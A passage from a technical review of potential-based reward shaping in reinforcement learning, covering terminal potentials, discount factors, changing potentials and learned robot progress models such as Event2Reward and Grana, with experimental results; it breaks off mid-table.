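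The open grid was an easy test for distance, because without walls the distance to the goal is also the length of the shortest path. With walls, the shortest path can be longer. In the earlier dead-end example, Φ is 0.75 at the dead end and the only way out leads through states where Φ is 0. With γ = 0.9, the first step out has a shaping reward of −0.75, while standing still has one of only −0.075. Leaving remains the best policy if there is a task reward of 1 at the end of the four-step detour, but an agent that hasn't yet found the goal can't have learned that. Using V* as Φ would guide the agent out, because V* rises along the detour.

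*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* tested this in November 2026 using exact potential-based rewards. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid with a line of lava across it. The line had a single opening, its position changed from episode to episode, and touching lava ended the episode. The agent could see only a small area in front of it and had no memory. It learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Ten runs for each condition gave these average success rates over the whole of training:

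| Size of the agent's view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

Straight-line distance made no detectable difference, while shortest-path distance helped a lot. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The experimenters chose these comparisons in advance, which makes the result more convincing than most in this area. But measuring the shortest path requires a map, which the agent never saw and which nobody has in many real tasks.

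### Where an episode ends

An episode's final state has a value of zero because no reward follows it. This must also hold in the shaped task, so Φ must be zero at that state. Otherwise the return keeps an extra term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which can change the best policy because the agent's actions influence where and when the episode ends.

With a single goal, the leftover may be harmless. Keeping Φ = 1 at the end of the corridor only adds 0.9 to the reward for getting there. But the leftover can change the best policy when an episode can end in several ways. Grześ (2017) gives an example in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a Φ of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a Φ of 1,000. The starting state has a Φ of 0. With shaping, the first choice earns 100 + 10γ and the second earns 1,000γ,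 so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting Φ to zero in both final states makes the agent prefer the first again.

This rule has a side effect when Φ is negative, as it is when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal. Any ending, including a fatal one, then raises Φ to zero and gives the agent a positive shaping reward. In the lava experiment, an agent halfway to the goal by straight-line distance got about +0.5 for stepping into lava, against at most +0.12 for a step toward the goal. Dying is still not the best policy, because the shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same amount either way and only the goal has a task reward. But an agent early in training hasn't learned that. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* reports that, with the 7 × 7 view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping,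 28.9% with shortest-path shaping and 53.3% with straight-line shaping. With the 5 × 5 view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. The theorem doesn't rule out these deaths, which would be crashes on a real robot.

Time limits are harder to handle. Grześ requires Φ to be zero wherever an episode stops, even if it reaches the time limit in an ordinary state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) followed this rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid with a 250-step limit, after lowering Φ by about 20 everywhere except in final states. Setting Φ to zero at the time limit then produced a large positive reward, and some agents kept returning to a spot where an earlier episode had timed out. The lava experiment kept the ordinary Φ at the time limit, which left an error of at most about 4% of the largest Φ.

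The right value of Φ at the time limit depends on how the learning algorithm handles the cut-off. If it treats the cut-off as the end of the episode, with a value of zero, Φ must be zero there too. If it treats the cut-off as an interruption and uses its own estimate of the future return, the ordinary Φ is correct, because that estimate already has Φ subtracted from it.

### A matching discount factor

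The shaping reward must use the same γ that the agent uses to discount future rewards. Without γ, the shaping reward becomes the plain difference, and the agent in the dead end again does best by staying there, even with a task reward of 1 at the goal.

When the discount factors match, the return from the detour is the same, but standing still is much worse. The small penalty for waiting accounts for the whole difference, and it is essential to preserving the best policy.

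Jeon and colleagues deliberately broke this condition. Their agent discounted with γ = 0.99, but they used γ = 1 in the shaping reward because it made training much faster and more stable. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. The leftover reward for the level of progress is small when the agent's γ is close to 1, but an agent that can collect it for long enough may still get a higher return from doing so than from finishing the task.

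### A progress measure that changes during training

A designer may want to improve Φ while the agent learns, for instance by fitting it to new data. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this can be safe if each state's Φ is the one in force when the agent is there:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

When the agent enters s′ at time t + 1, the reward adds Φₜ₊₁(s′). When the agent leaves s′ on the next step, the reward subtracts the same value, so everything cancels as before except −Φ₀(s₀). If a programmer instead uses the old Φ for both terms of the first step and the new Φ for both terms of the next, the agent keeps the difference, Φₜ(s′) − Φₜ₊₁(s′). It could then gain reward by visiting states whose Φ is about to fall.

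Bahrpeyma describes how ordinary training software can cause this kind of error. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the software updates Φ for the state the agent entered but keeps the old number for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current Φ is sound at that moment, but each later change to Φ gives the learner a slightly different problem. Bahrpeyma also cautions that if Φ depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience, the proof covers a larger problem that includes them, and doesn't automatically show that the best policy in the original task is unchanged.

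Harutyunyan and colleagues used a changing Φ in a method meant to turn any reward into a potential-based one. A designer often knows what the agent should do ("move right or down") but not how to express it as a Φ. The method trains a second value function, alongside the main one, on the negative of the designer's reward and uses its current estimates as Φ. This Φ depends on the action as well as the state. Once it settles, the shaping reward equals the designer's reward on average. In a test that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the method learned faster than the four alternatives they tried and balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes.

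They wrongly argued that the best policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero, because the shaping rewards of an episode then add up to −Φ₀, which is zero. That sum is correct at the beginning of the episode, but an agent choosing an action at time t receives only the rewards from t onward, which add up to −Φₜ(s, a). By then Φₜ is no longer zero, and because it depends on the action, it can change which action looks best.

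A quicker check leads to the same conclusion. If the shaping reward equals the designer's reward on average, both must have the same best policies, and the designer's reward was arbitrary and could distract the agent from its task. The method's good results on the 20 × 20 grid came from 100 episodes of training, so they don't show what it would have learned with more training. Other researchers later identified the flaw and fixed it with a correction term. The corrected method preserved the best policy but no longer sped up learning, even when the advice was useful. This is probably because adding the current Φₜ(s, a) back before choosing an action largely recovers the values the agent would have learned without advice, so the advice has little influence on what the agent does.

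### Shaping as a head start

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that the theorem's main limit is that a bad Φ can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the best policy is unchanged. The reason lies in how shaping affects a learner, which is known exactly for simple learners.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that use Q-learning. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but each of its action-value estimates starts out higher by Φ(s). Give both the same experience and look at the corrections they make. The first agent's error is

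r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent's estimates are Q + Φ, so its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression. Both agents therefore make the same correction, so their estimates still differ by Φ(s) afterwards, and by induction they always will. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so if the agents choose actions by comparing estimates, as almost all such agents do, they behave identically.

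So for these learners, adding a fixed potential-based reward throughout training has the same effect as writing Φ into the table of estimates before the first step. Wiewiora recommends the second approach when the states fit in a table. Setting a neural network's starting estimates to a chosen function is hard, so a shaping reward is the easier way to supply the same information, but the equivalence is then only approximate. The equivalence also fails if Φ changes during training.

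Starting estimates strongly affect exploration. If they are too high, every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. If they are too low, the agent may keep repeating a mediocre action because its estimate has risen above the others. Wiewiora cites results showing that an agent with low starting estimates can take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal, while high estimates keep the time polynomial in environments without randomness. Grześ mentions that for algorithms that rely on optimism, Φ should be at least V* everywhere.

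An ordinary progress measure can easily fail that test. In the corridor, Φ runs from 0 to 0.75 before the goal, while V* runs from 0.73 to 1. Adding a constant to Φ in every state except the goal would fix this. The constant doesn't change the best policy, but it does change how the agent explores.

Müller and Kudenko show how sensitive learning can be to the starting estimates. When a Q-learning agent tries an action for the first time, its estimate rises only if the reward, including shaping, exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. They gave an agent in a 25 × 25 grid the ideal potential, Φ = V*, and varied only the starting estimates. With estimates of 1 or −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With estimates of 0, it learned quickly but took a while to become consistent. Moving the starting value 0.01 away from zero removed that delay.

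### When progress earns a penalty

The discount factor creates a further problem for small steps. Suppose a robot is 80% of the way through a task and its next action takes it to 80.5%. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward is

0.99 × 0.805 − 0.80 ≈ −0.003

The robot receives a penalty even though it has made real progress. By Müller and Kudenko's formula, an improvement earns a positive reward only if it is larger than (1 − γ)Φ/γ, which is about 0.008 here. A robot that needs 500 equal steps to reach the goal makes 0.002 of progress with each step, so its shaping rewards turn negative about 20% of the way through and stay negative until the end.

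This is consistent with the theorem. Standing still would have given a reward of −0.008, so progress is still the better choice, and an agent with accurate estimates would rank it higher. But if an agent's estimates all start at zero, its estimate for the first good action drops below those for the actions it hasn't tried, so it tries those next.

Subtracting 1 from Φ, so that it runs from −1 to 0, makes the reward for the same step positive, at about +0.007. But standing still also earns a positive reward, +0.002, as do some small steps backwards. Müller and Kudenko show that no such shift gets both cases right when progress can change by arbitrarily small amounts. They suggest a Φ that grows exponentially with progress, so that whether a step earns a positive reward depends on its size and not on how far along the agent is. With the growth rate they used, a step from 0.80 to 0.805 would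 earn a positive reward and standing still would earn a negative one.

The constant also mattered in their tests with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a standard task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a penalty of 1 per step. With the car's speed as Φ, only two of the shifts they tried led to reliable solutions, and the one given by their formula worked best. In the pole-balancing task, all the shifts in one direction beat the unshaped agent, while shifts in the other direction made the agent fail almost completely.

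### When shaping speeds up learning

In an early theory of learning speed, Laud and DeJong define the reward horizon as, roughly, how many decisions an agent must look ahead to tell from the rewards which action is best. The horizon can be as long as the whole task when the only reward is at the goal, but it is a single step when Φ = V*. The learning time of an algorithm they designed grows exponentially with the horizon, but it depends on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit rather than the total number of states.

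In the task of ten choices with four options each, a Φ that cuts the horizon from ten steps to two lets the agent compare only 16 sequences at a time, instead of about a million. A misleading Φ doesn't shorten the horizon, because the agent still has to look past the misleading part.

More recent theory also needs a good Φ. In *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, Halconruy (2025) describes work by Gupta and colleagues (2022) that uses an estimate of V* to direct exploration toward promising states and cap implausibly high value estimates. Gupta and colleagues proved tighter limits on how much reward the agent loses while learning, but they assumed that an accurate estimate of V* was available in advance. Halconruy studies how to learn that estimate.

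For a long time, most of the experimental support came from grids and other small problems. In 2023, Jeon and colleagues tried potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed. The agent controlled ten leg joints. They compared three set-ups, with ten training runs each. The first used only the basic rewards, mainly for matching the commanded speed. The second added level rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. The third added rewards for the same three measures in potential-based form.

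The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but its performance varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for level rewards and 2.0 for the basic rewards alone. Its performance also held up much better when the experimenters changed the weight of a shaping reward to anything between a tenth and ten times its original value. Level rewards with large weights made the robot hold the preferred posture at the expense of running. At the original weights, the robot with level rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested height, while the one with potential-based rewards averaged 0.639.

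This is weak evidence against shaping as a way to speed up sparse tasks. The robot already received a reward for its speed at every step, so it needed little extra guidance, and an upright posture doesn't measure progress toward anything. The experiment is better evidence that a potential-based reward is easier to tune, although the shaping term used γ = 1, so it didn't quite have the form that the theorem covers.

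Test results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *RECREG* (2026) studied agents that must learn under safety rules. In a gridworld, an automatically generated potential made one algorithm slightly unstable, and that algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy. A second algorithm collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A different kind of shaping, based on replaying cycles of behaviour, helped both algorithms. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) used the agent's own value estimates as the potential, which sped up learning in some environments and slowed it in others.

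The grid experiment that compared distance measures gives the best clue to when shaping helps. Without shaping, the agents in the lava task soon learned to avoid dying, but they failed because they couldn't find the opening. Of the episodes that ran out of time, 88% ended on the near side of the lava. Shortest-path distance provided the missing information because it leads agents through the opening.

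The experimenters also ran the task with a wall in place of the lava. Unshaped agents with the 7 × 7 view already averaged 0.89 over training, and neither distance measure improved on that. With the 5 × 5 view, shaping seems to have hurt. Unshaped agents averaged 0.94, and straight-line shaping lowered this to 0.82. Shortest-path shaping averaged 0.65 because three of its ten runs never learned the task and went in loops, while the other seven did well. With so few runs, the shortest-path drop was not statistically significant.

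The form of the reward mattered even more. As a control, the experimenters gave 20 agents the straight-line reward but ignored losses, and none learned either task.

An obvious possible cause of the loops under shortest-path shaping was that Φ was negative, so every step spent far from the goal earned a small positive reward. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more total reward, before discounting, than one that reached the goal (about 2.6 against 2.1). The experimenters tested this by adding 1 to Φ, which turned the small reward for waiting into a small penalty, but two of ten new runs still never learned. The experimenters suggest that an agent with a narrow view may be unable to learn value estimates that depend on its position in the whole grid, or that the software's automatic rescaling of rewards may interfere, but they tested neither idea.

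## Estimating progress in robot tasks

In the grid experiments, a designer could calculate Φ from the agent's position. When a robot folds a shirt, its cameras record images and its joint sensors record angles, but neither directly measures how much of the shirt is folded. Someone therefore has to build a progress model that estimates Φ from these recordings. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 114 methods that use large pretrained models to evaluate robot behaviour, and many of them estimate progress. The source of a model's progress measure matters most for the reward. This source can be program code, elapsed time, comparisons between moments or human labels.

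### Code written by a language model

In a simulator, a program can look up the position of every object, so a progress model can be a few lines of code. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write this code from a description of the simulator's variables, a sentence or so about the task and a small library of functions for calculating distances and rotations. The code returns a number for each subtask and indicates whether that number should rise or fall as the robot makes progress. The progress model isn't trained, so it has no training target.

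In one task, two robot hands have to grip a cup by its two handles and turn it. GPT-4 Turbo's code measures the average distance from the hands to the handles, and then the angle between the cup's orientation and the target orientation, both of which should fall as the task progresses.

Sarukkai and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching levels of progress it had rarely visited, rather than for progress itself. They divided each measure into bins, 20 for the first subtask and 1,000 for the last, and counted how often the agent had reached each combined level of progress. The bonus for reaching a level was proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, so the bonus at the 100th visit was a tenth of the bonus at the first. They added this bonus to the task reward, and the finer bins in the last subtask encouraged the agent to explore near the goal.

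On 20 two-handed tasks, this counting method had an average success rate of 0.59. Using the progress numbers directly as a level reward gave 0.45, and counting visits to bins unrelated to progress gave 0.34. Most of the gap between 0.59 and 0.45 comes from three tasks. With the level reward, the agent never learned to bring a kettle's spout to a bucket, almost never got the cap off a bottle (0.04, against 0.94 with the counting method) and usually failed to open one kind of door (0.31, against 0.99). The level reward did better on five tasks. It had only one training run per task, while the counting method had five.

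Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of scaling and weighting a direct reward. An agent rewarded for its current level of progress can also collect more reward by stopping short of the goal, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Success was sensitive to small choices in the code. Without the helper library, GPT-4 Turbo added the object's speed to the progress measure for a catching task, and success fell from 0.76 to zero. When it also had to set the bins itself, it got the ranges of several variables wrong in the cup task, and success fell from 0.97 to zero.

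*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2025) also uses generated code, but turns it into a potential-based reward. In its method, PRM4RL, GPT-4o splits a task into subtasks, then writes code that identifies the robot's current subtask and a progress function for each subtask. The potential Φ is the number of completed subtasks plus the completed fraction of the current one, so 2.5 means halfway through the third. The agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step and a bonus for success.

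In tests on simulated robot arms, with five runs per task, PRM4RL succeeded almost every time at lifting an object out of a hole and at standing a peg upright, while the competing methods stayed below 15%. PRM4RL also tells the policy which subtask it is in, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A second comparison does, because the researchers kept the subtask information but used Φ itself as the reward at every step. The success rate then rose at first and later fell, even as the agent kept collecting more reward per episode.

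A sample of GPT-4o's code, for picking up an object and moving it to a goal, shows how badly a plausible progress function can go wrong:

- **Approaching:** The code compares the gripper's distance from the object with its "initial" distance, but calculates both from the gripper's current position. They are equal until the object moves, so progress stays at zero during the approach.
- **Grasping:** Progress is the height of the gripper above the object's starting point. It falls as the gripper comes down to take hold.
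- **Carrying:** The code divides the remaining distance by the distance the object has already moved. When the object is 1 cm off the table and 20 cm from the goal, this gives 1 − 20 = −19 for the subtask, and Φ is −17.
- **Finishing:** Φ is 1 on completion, although it was above 2 when the object was close to the goal.

As a level reward, this Φ would make lifting the object about the worst thing the robot could do. As a potential, it leaves the best policy alone if the theorem's other conditions hold, but the robot still gets a reward of about −18 the first time it lifts the object, which could put off a learner for a long time. (The researchers present the code as an example of GPT-4o's output, not as the code behind a particular result.)

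Code that estimates progress also needs access to the state. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues point out that outside a simulator, the relevant state variables are usually noisy, incomplete or missing. Most progress models for real robots therefore work from images.

### Time in demonstrations

Frames in a video of a successful demonstration can be labeled by the fraction of the video that has elapsed, without manual annotation. If the demonstration lasts 40 seconds, the frame at 10 seconds gets a label of 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. The model receives images and an instruction, and learns to predict the label. Some models predict the time remaining instead, and Liang and colleagues mention one, RynnValue, that predicts it in seconds. With a reward of −1 per second and no discounting, the negative of the time remaining is the value function of the demonstrator's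 policy, so it is close to the ideal potential if the demonstrator is good.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) trains a model on sets of three frames from expert videos: an initial, a current and a goal frame. If these are frames 20, 70 and 120, the target is (70 − 20)/(120 − 20) = 0.5. The model outputs a bell curve over possible values, and the mean of the curve is used as Φ. The robot's reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

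A robot that is still learning gets into situations that no expert video contains, and the model may give them high scores. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues keep training the model while the robot practises and pull its estimates for the robot's own trials toward zero. They do this for successful trials too, which works against what the model learned from the experts.

On three simulated tasks learned in sequence, ProgAgent beat the best alternative for each task by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 percentage points. Removing the pull toward zero lowered its success rate, but Tan and colleagues didn't test ProgAgent without the progress reward, so their results don't show what that reward contributed.

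Time labels are flawed because they keep rising even when a robot drops a cup and has to pick it up again. Designers can leave such recordings out, but then the model has no examples of failure in its training data when it starts scoring a robot that is still learning. ReWiND plays parts of demonstrations in reverse so that the label falls. According to Liang and colleagues, it also marks the position of only the first frame in the sequence, which stops the model from inferring progress from the frame count.

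Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) object in *Event2Reward* that editing a demonstration can't add failures that weren't in it. A demonstration of lifting a cup, played in reverse, shows the gripper gently lowering the cup to the table, not the cup rolling away on its side.

### Comparing two moments

Judging which of two images shows more progress may be easier than assigning a progress value to either one. Robo-Dopamine (2025) takes images of the start and the goal, plus a "before" and an "after" image, and outputs a "hop" between −1 and 1 that represents the change in progress from before to after. Nie and colleagues report that the model's training targets are differences between progress values based on the stages of a task.

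Robo-Dopamine combines hops into total progress by scaling each forward hop to the distance that remains and each backward hop to the progress already made, which keeps the total between 0 and 1. From a total of 0.6, a hop of +0.5 covers half of the remaining 0.4 and gives 0.8, while a hop of −0.5 loses half of the 0.6 and gives 0.3.

Rewarding the robot directly with the estimated change in progress can let it collect reward by moving back and forth, because a model's estimates for opposite moves need not cancel. If the model scores a push forward at +0.10 and the matching pull back at −0.08, each round trip yields a net reward of about 0.02, and the robot can repeat it many times. Using a running total of the changes as the potential prevents this, but errors then build up in the total, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues note in chains of comparisons generally. When Nie and colleagues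 tested Robo-Dopamine, they avoided the chain by always comparing the current moment with the start of the episode.

### Labelled stages and events

People can also label the recordings. Asking them for a progress number at every moment is slow and unreliable, so researchers ask easier questions and calculate the numbers from the answers.

SARM divides a task into stages, and predicts the current stage and the progress within it separately. It needs a new stage classifier for each new set of stages. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, avoid this by describing the subtasks in words. Their model receives camera images and a list of subtasks, picks the one the robot is working on and estimates how much of it is complete. With K subtasks, k of them finished and a fraction p of the current one done, total progress is

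Φ = (k + p) / K

Suppose a robot is assembling a model aeroplane in nine subtasks. It has finished six and is halfway through inserting a screw, so Φ = 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, Φ falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and the robot keeps the credit for finished subtasks such as attaching the wing. The formula assumes that finished subtasks stay finished, which would be wrong if the falling screw knocked the wing off.

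To make training targets, annotators mark where each subtask ends and which intervals were clumsy or lost progress. A program turns the marks into a progress curve that rises more slowly during clumsy stretches and, after a failure, drops back to its value at the start of the subtask. Annotation took 1.5 minutes per minute of video this way, compared with 2.6 when annotators drew the curve by hand. Reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without changes, compared with 76% of the hand-drawn curves.

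Speed matters when a model has to score thousands of robot trials. Grana takes about 0.16 seconds per query on one GPU. Cao and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra estimate progress through the same subtasks, which took about 42 seconds per query. At one query per second of video, using GPT-6 Astra cost about $38 for a trial of under six minutes.

Nie and colleagues ask annotators for even less. Event2Reward keeps time labels for smooth successes, and uses other recordings only to learn which moments have more progress than which. Annotators mark four kinds of event: a stall, a loss followed by recovery, a loss without recovery, and a point after which nothing more is achieved. For a cup that slips and is then back in the gripper, the training penalty is

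[Φ(slipped) − min(Φ(before), Φ(recovered)) + m]²

when the bracket is positive, and zero otherwise. The margin m is usually 0.1. If the model gives 0.50 before the slip and 0.45 after the recovery, it avoids a penalty by scoring the slipped cup at 0.35 or lower. Nobody has to decide what the slipped cup is really worth.

The researchers kept 72,592 of about 100,000 recordings of real robots, including 46,958 failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled them independently. The paper gives agreement figures for only one source, where their labels for the main type of event matched 88% of the time. Reviewers examined the disagreements.

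### What happened to the policies

Event2Reward has the most complete policy experiment of these methods. It used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, with four suites of ten tasks each. The robot started with π0.5, a pretrained policy that the researchers had tuned on one demonstration per task and then frozen. They used reinforcement learning to train a small second policy to correct the robot's movements. The task reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Three groups of robots also received γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ from Robo-Dopamine, Event2Reward or Robometer. Robometer is a model that combines time labels with judgments of success and comparisons between whole trials.

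The table gives average success rates (%) near the end of training, with five runs per task.

| Suite | Task reward only | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8 | 36.7 | 34.0 | 46.9 |
| Object | 47.4 | 57.6 | 60.6 | 72.2 |
| Goal | 66.4 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 76.3 |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8 | 31.7 | 40.9 | 54.6 |

The "task reward only" column shows the results for Event2Reward's robots without the progress term. Adding the term improved results by 18 percentage points on average. The other two models used the same formula, but Robometer's robots did ten points worse on the Goal suite than those without the term. This is consistent with the theorem, since a poor Φ can slow learning without changing the best policy.

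The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the progress reward, because Nie and colleagues adapted Event2Reward to each suite with 200 recorded trials that the robots trained without it didn't have. Robometer had the same 200 trials, so its lower scores reflect how it used them. Robo-Dopamine had one demonstration per task, as its procedure prescribes.

To find out which labels mattered, the researchers trained several versions of the model from a common starting point and used each to train robots on four LIBERO-10 tasks:

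| Labels used in further training | Success near the end of training (%) |
|---|---|
| Time | 46.1 |
| Time, plus which of two whole trials was better | 46.9 |
| Time, plus events | 74.7 |
| Events only | 17.9 |
| No progress model (task reward only) | 27.1 |

The second version could tell successful trials from failed ones about 95% of the time, but this barely helped the robots. A shaping reward depends on when progress changes during a trial, and classifying the whole trial as a success or failure doesn't provide that information.

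The version with only event labels often put moments in the right order, but gave all of them nearly the same number. Its Φ typically varied by 0.002 within a trial, so its robots should have learned much like robots given only the task reward, but they scored nine points lower. Because the two rewards were nearly identical, that gap is a useful measure of the noise in these results. The 29-point gain from adding events to time labels is much larger than that gap.

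The large collection of recordings helped less than one might expect. Nie and colleagues repeated the Object suite with a model that was not trained on those recordings but was still adapted to the 200 trials. Its robots reached 70.1%, against 72.2% for the full model. The full model's robots also did better on average over all of training, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference was −2.5 to +9.2 points. A few labelled trials of the task itself may help more than a great many trials of other tasks.

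Event2Reward also improved success rates on real robots. After 30 minutes of training, the robots succeeded 60.0% of the time on three connector-insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the task reward alone. On three tasks with larger objects, such as stacking bowls, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. Each task had three training runs per reward and 20 test trials per run. For each new task, a person spent about a minute labelling five imperfect trials.

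Cao and colleagues applied Grana to recorded trials rather than letting a robot practise with the reward. In one experiment, an algorithm learned from these recordings, using changes in Grana's Φ as the reward. The robots then inserted a star-shaped piece in 65% of trials and moved tubes to a rack in 67%, compared with 50% and 42% for the best rival progress model. The first task had 20 trials and the second had 12, so each gap is three successes.

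In another experiment, the robots imitated recorded actions and gave more weight to those that raised Φ. This raised the success rate from 42% to 58% on each of two assembly tasks lasting three to five minutes. In a second round, in which all the new recordings were successes, the success rate was 75% with weighting and 50% without it on one task, and 67% and 42% on the other. Each figure comes from 12 trials, so each gap is only two or three successes, but weighting did better in all four comparisons. The second round is more interesting because success-or-failure labels could not have distinguished the useful actions in the new recordings from the wasted ones.

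### Do these rewards preserve the best policy?

Several of these papers cite Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, which requires a task reward whose best policy is worth preserving. The shaping reward must multiply the next state's potential, Φ, by the discount factor before subtracting the current state's potential. Φ must also be zero when the episode ends, and it must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the best policy.

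| Method | Separate task reward | Progress reward | Φ while the policy learns | Φ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event2Reward | Yes | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Frozen | Zero |
| PRM4RL | Yes | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Fixed code | Not specified |
| ProgAgent | No | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Retrained | Not specified |
| Grana, learning from recordings | No | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Frozen | Not specified |

Event2Reward meets all four conditions. Its robots choose five movements at a time, so the formula uses γ⁵ instead of γ when all five are carried out. In simulation, Φ is zero after a success and at the time limit, and the learning algorithm counts no reward after either. A robot with Φ = 0.95 that completes the task on its next move receives only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, because it has already received most of its reward. If it runs out of time instead, it receives −0.95, which is lower by exactly 1, the task reward.

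PRM4RL has a success bonus, the right discount and a Φ that is fixed during training, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues don't say what happens to Φ when an episode ends. If episodes can time out, any Φ left at the end favours stopping in the state where Φ is highest, which in the sample code is just short of the goal.

The PPO settings also include an unusually low discount factor of 0.8. At Φ = 2, a robot would have to complete half a subtask in a single step to earn a positive shaping reward, so nearly all good steps after the first subtask would bring a penalty.

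ProgAgent's claim is the weakest. Tan and colleagues write that their formula guarantees policy invariance, but the progress term is the only reward their robot receives, so there is no original best policy to preserve. If Φ were zero at the end, every policy would have the same return, as in the corridor. If Φ keeps its final value, the robot is in effect rewarded for a high final score from the progress model, which changes as the robot practises. A change in Φ can be harmless when there is a separate task reward, but here it changes what the robot is being trained to do.

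Sarukkai and colleagues don't claim policy invariance, and a bonus for rarely visited states isn't potential-based. The bonus would matter less if it shrank as visits accumulated, but they rescale it to a fixed average.

Cao and colleagues don't claim invariance for Grana either. They use plain differences, which add a small reward for the level of Φ itself when γ is below 1. Including the missing γ wouldn't restore the guarantee, which concerns the optimal policy under a task reward, because this experiment has no task reward. Grana can also use later frames to estimate progress at an earlier moment, but only because the trials are already over. The imitation experiment is safer in one respect, since a robot that copies recorded actions can't learn to repeat a new loop of actions to collect more reward. It can still copy the wrong actions if Φ rises when a screw only looks as though it has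 gone in.

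## Do learned progress scores follow the task?

Event2Reward trained robots much better once its progress model had learned from labelled setbacks, but few robot recordings contain any. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), most large public collections consist mainly of successful demonstrations by people or expert policies.

As time passes in a successful demonstration, the arm moves through its routine, objects leave their starting places and more of the task gets done. A model trained to predict the elapsed fraction of the video can rely on any of these cues, because all of them fit the labels. Zhang and colleagues note that such methods often assume that later states are closer to completion. That is true of the training videos, so adding more of them won't reveal whether the model is tracking the task or another cue.

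Cues such as elapsed time and the robot's movements stop matching task progress when the robot makes mistakes. Nie and colleagues describe a recording in which a robot spends 26.4 seconds failing to pick up a fork before it gets everything into a box. If the recording lasted a minute, labels based on elapsed time would rise by 0.44 during that stall. A robot can also wipe a table with an empty gripper, put an object in the wrong basket, or drop a pot behind the stove after carrying it most of the way.

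Careful labels like Grana's can handle these cases. In one training example from Cao and colleagues, the robot loses a screw and spends 19 seconds fetching a drill and putting it back. The target doesn't rise during that time.

An easier option is to turn videos of successes into examples of failure, by cutting them short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Lee and colleagues generated 54,135 examples in these two ways. But real mistakes are often subtler than a swapped instruction. For example, when a robot puts the right object in the wrong basket, nearly everything in the video matches the instruction.

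### A benchmark with real setbacks

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues introduced RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos for testing whether a score follows the state of the task. The videos show five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the videos show failures that such policies produce.

The hardest cases form four contrast suites. The first compares motions that work with motions that don't, such as pressing a switch that fails to flip. The second compares correct placements with wrong objects, wrong destinations and missed items. The third compares achievements that last with ones the robot later undoes. The fourth shows attempts from camera angles that hide the decisive evidence, usually alongside a view that shows it.

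*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) argues that completion percentages have no consistent true value across tasks, and that people can judge more directly whether progress is rising or falling. Liang and colleagues split each instruction into units, such as one book on the shelf, and wrote rules for when a unit gains or loses credit. Models proposed events, annotators checked them and added any that were missing, and a program calculated the score from the rules. In one video, a robot shelves books, then knocks the shelf over at 19.6 seconds, and this score drops to zero.

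The usual test of a progress model is value-order correlation, the correlation between its scores and elapsed time in successful attempts. It is 1 if the score rises in a straight line. Suppose a robot lifts a cup toward a shelf, drops it after three seconds, picks it up again and finishes. A score that follows the task would fall when the cup drops, so its correlation would be below 1.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
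|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
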